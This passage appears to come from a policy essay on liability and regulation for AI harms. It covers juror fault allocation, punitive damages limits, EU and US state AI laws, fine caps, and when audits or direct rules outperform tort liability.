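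The rate is low partly because only 137 of the 258 answers began in the range where the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to cross the threshold. Eight of those crossed. Jurors who crossed tended to give a new argument about the facts or no explanation, and none mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and called it a small adjustment.

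These results are mildly reassuring about rules with sudden jumps. But the participants answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and no participant set punitive damages or estimated the risk of a catastrophe. So the experiment gives little guidance on whether juries could apply a near-miss penalty such as Weil's.

The jurors' treatment of the AI system was a bigger problem for deterrence. Thirty-six percent of them gave the system some of the fault in at least one story. When they had to reassign that fault, they gave some of it to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers. In 26 of 95 answers, they gave the victim or user more than if they had increased everyone's share proportionally.

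One juror first gave the deployer 40% of the fault and its AI system 15%, then lowered the deployer's share to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the deployer would owe $30,000, or $55,000 if it were also liable for its system's share. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users, which lets a victim collect the full award from either. In this case, the deployer would owe $75,000 if the user had no money. The proposal would not help when jurors shift the system's fault to the victim.

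### Limits on punitive damages

Some damages schedules in the economic literature set damages far above the measured harm. American courts can award punitive damages, but usually only with proof of malice or recklessness, which Weil expects most victims of AI accidents to lack.

Because the recklessness test depends on what the developer knew, a company that discovers a serious danger and releases its model anyway risks punitive damages, while one that never looked may owe only compensation.

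The Constitution limits the size of punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer won $4,000 in compensation and $2m in punitive damages because BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a $145m punitive award to plaintiffs who had received $1m in compensation. It said that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would be constitutional.

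A nine-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation is high enough to correct for undetected harm in many cases. If a firm pays for one accident in four, the right punitive award is three times the compensation. If it pays for one in ten, the right award is nine times the compensation. *Gore* allows higher ratios for injuries that are hard to detect.

Punitive damages for catastrophic risk fit much less easily within the constitutional limits. In Weil's clinical trial example, the victims receive $10m in compensation and $2bn in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to one. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $90m, or 4.5% of what his proposal requires. Courts may consider likely harm as well as actual harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and most victims of a catastrophe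 would be outside it. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement for such cases, but neither could remove the constitutional limits.

### European rules

The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective but does not have to prove negligence. Nguyen and colleagues note that if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them.

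The Directive also helps with hidden information. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if there was an obvious malfunction.

The Directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data. Payments rise with the harm and have no overall ceiling, but they do not cover business property or purely financial loss, which could make up much of the damage from an attack on a power grid. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence weakens one of the main advantages of strict liability, the incentive to discover new dangers.

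The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability, while letting courts order disclosure and presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims outside product liability still depend mainly on national law.

The EU AI Act penalises conduct, whether or not it causes harm. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking their duties under the Act or refusing to give it information or access. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

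### State laws on frontier AI

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law largely follows the other two. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It is also the first American AI law to require outside audits, a requirement that applies to developers with annual revenue above $500m.

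Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut the act's maximum fines from $10m to $1m for a first violation, and from $30m to $3m for later ones. The lower maximums may also affect punitive damages, since under *Gore* courts consider comparable civil penalties.

| Law | What leads to a payment | Does it rise with severity? | Where it stops |
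|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Harm from a lack of reasonable care | Yes, for the harms it covers | What the firm can pay |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm to individuals from a defective product | Yes | What the firm can pay |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breach of a duty | With the gravity of the breach | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Breach of a duty | With the severity of the violation | $1m per violation |
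| New York and Illinois laws | Breach of a duty | Only within the cap | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

The state caps on fines are too low to induce expensive precautions. If a regulator required the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable developer would save $145m by choosing the basic regime instead, so a $3m fine would not deter it. If the developer had a turnover of $10bn, the largest European fine would be $300m, which would deter it if the regulator detected the breach about half the time.

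Low fines can also fail to get developers to report accidents honestly. Suppose a developer that has caused $50m of harm pays for all of it if it reports the accident, but has only a one-in-four chance of paying if it stays silent. Staying silent saves it $37.5m on average. If the state also caught one silent developer in four, a $1m fine would add only $0.25m to the expected cost of silence. Low fines are more likely to work when an incident has caused no harm that anyone could sue over, because reporting it then costs the developer little.

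Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the government technology supplier Carahsoft. Because the clock starts only when the developer learns of the incident, a developer can still avoid the deadline by not reviewing its logs. It can also be unclear how long these rules will last. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard."

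### When to regulate conduct directly

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than direct rules when firms know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. This is usually true of AI developers. Weil adds that no regulator could write rules that would make arbitrarily capable systems safe. But a firm's better knowledge helps the public only if the firm uses it, and Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A regulator that collected incident reports from every developer could also learn things that no single firm knows.

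Regulation becomes more attractive when firms cannot pay for the harm they might cause. The largest developers can pay for most ordinary accidents but not for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can even make matters worse after a first disaster, because a developer that expects to lose everything in court may take large risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Developers are most likely to escape a lawsuit when the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace, such as a cyberattack by someone who downloaded a published model. Weil accepts that tort law cannot address some harms. For example, if one company publishes a model and its rivals then skimp on safety to keep up, no court will hold that company liable for the rivals' accidents.

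Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise safe firms too. This advantage matters less for frontier AI because there are few large developers to supervise. A $5m annual audit would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1tn catastrophe by one in 200,000.

The strongest arguments for regulating catastrophic AI risk are that developers cannot pay for the harm and that they have reasons not to look for danger. Liability works better for everyday harm to identifiable victims. Ramakrishnan argued in a 2024 newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks it is urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while understanding of AI safety remains immature.

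Shavell also showed in 1984 that using liability and regulation together is generally best. For the firm with an accident risk of 0.1 × e^(−x), efficient care is $1.61m if its accident would do $50m of harm and $0.69m if it would do $20m. If these two kinds of firm were equally common, a regulator that could not tell them apart and was using regulation alone would do best to require $1.25m of care from each, which is too little for the firm that would do more harm and too much for the other.

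If firms are also strictly liable, a high-harm firm that can pay full damages will spend $1.61m on safety even if the regulator requires less. The regulator can therefore lower its standard to $0.69m, so that the low-harm firm spends no more than it should. A high-harm firm with only $15m to lose would still have to spend $0.69m, rather than the $0.41m it would spend under liability alone. If complying with the standard excused firms from damages, a rule Segerson opposed for polluters, no firm would spend more than the regulator required.

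### Making care observable

A safety rule improves on liability only if someone can check whether a firm has followed it. Suppose that, in the $50m example, an annual audit would detect a firm that fails to take moderate care one time in four, and would never flag a careful firm.

If the firm can pay damages in full, the audit is enough for negligence liability to make it take care. Without care, the firm expects to pay $1.25m in damages, which is more than the $1m cost of taking care. A firm with only $15m expects to pay less than $0.4m, so it still takes no care. But a regulator can fine that firm for failing the audit, without waiting for an accident. Any fine above $4m would be enough by itself to make the firm take care, and the firm could pay it. This is the clearest case in which a direct rule does better than liability, though the fine would exceed the caps in all three states.

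Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little may pass easily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. This makes it riskier for a developer to promise precautions it does not take.

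Outside evaluators can test a model's behaviour directly, which may reveal dangers that don't appear in paperwork. Ramakrishnan doubts that these evaluators are independent enough. Former employees of frontier AI companies founded many of the leading testing organisations, and he thinks it likely that many of the experts still hold shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, though a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

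Good records also help. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. This would make it harder to escape liability by deleting logs or never keeping them.

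Ramakrishnan suggests linking damages to precautions that a court can easily check. A developer that caused harm would owe extra damages if it had not hired credible outside investigators or had failed to disclose the incident. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used. These penalties apply only if harm occurs, so they still work poorly when the developer expects any large accident to ruin it. Personal liability also exposes the directors' own wealth, which is small compared with the damage from a catastrophe but matters a great deal to them.

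Much care would remain hidden even with all of these measures. An auditor can rarely tell how hard a company's testers looked for problems, what warnings its engineers never raised, or what safety research it could have done.

Rules about visible care can also draw effort away from hidden care. Suppose a developer has enough skilled engineers for only one of two precautions, each costing $1m. A documented test would remove $1.2m of expected harm, while a careful search for unknown faults would remove $3m but leave no record. If the developer had to pay for all harm, it would choose the search. If it also expected a $2m fine for skipping the test, it would choose the test instead, raising expected harm by $1.8m.
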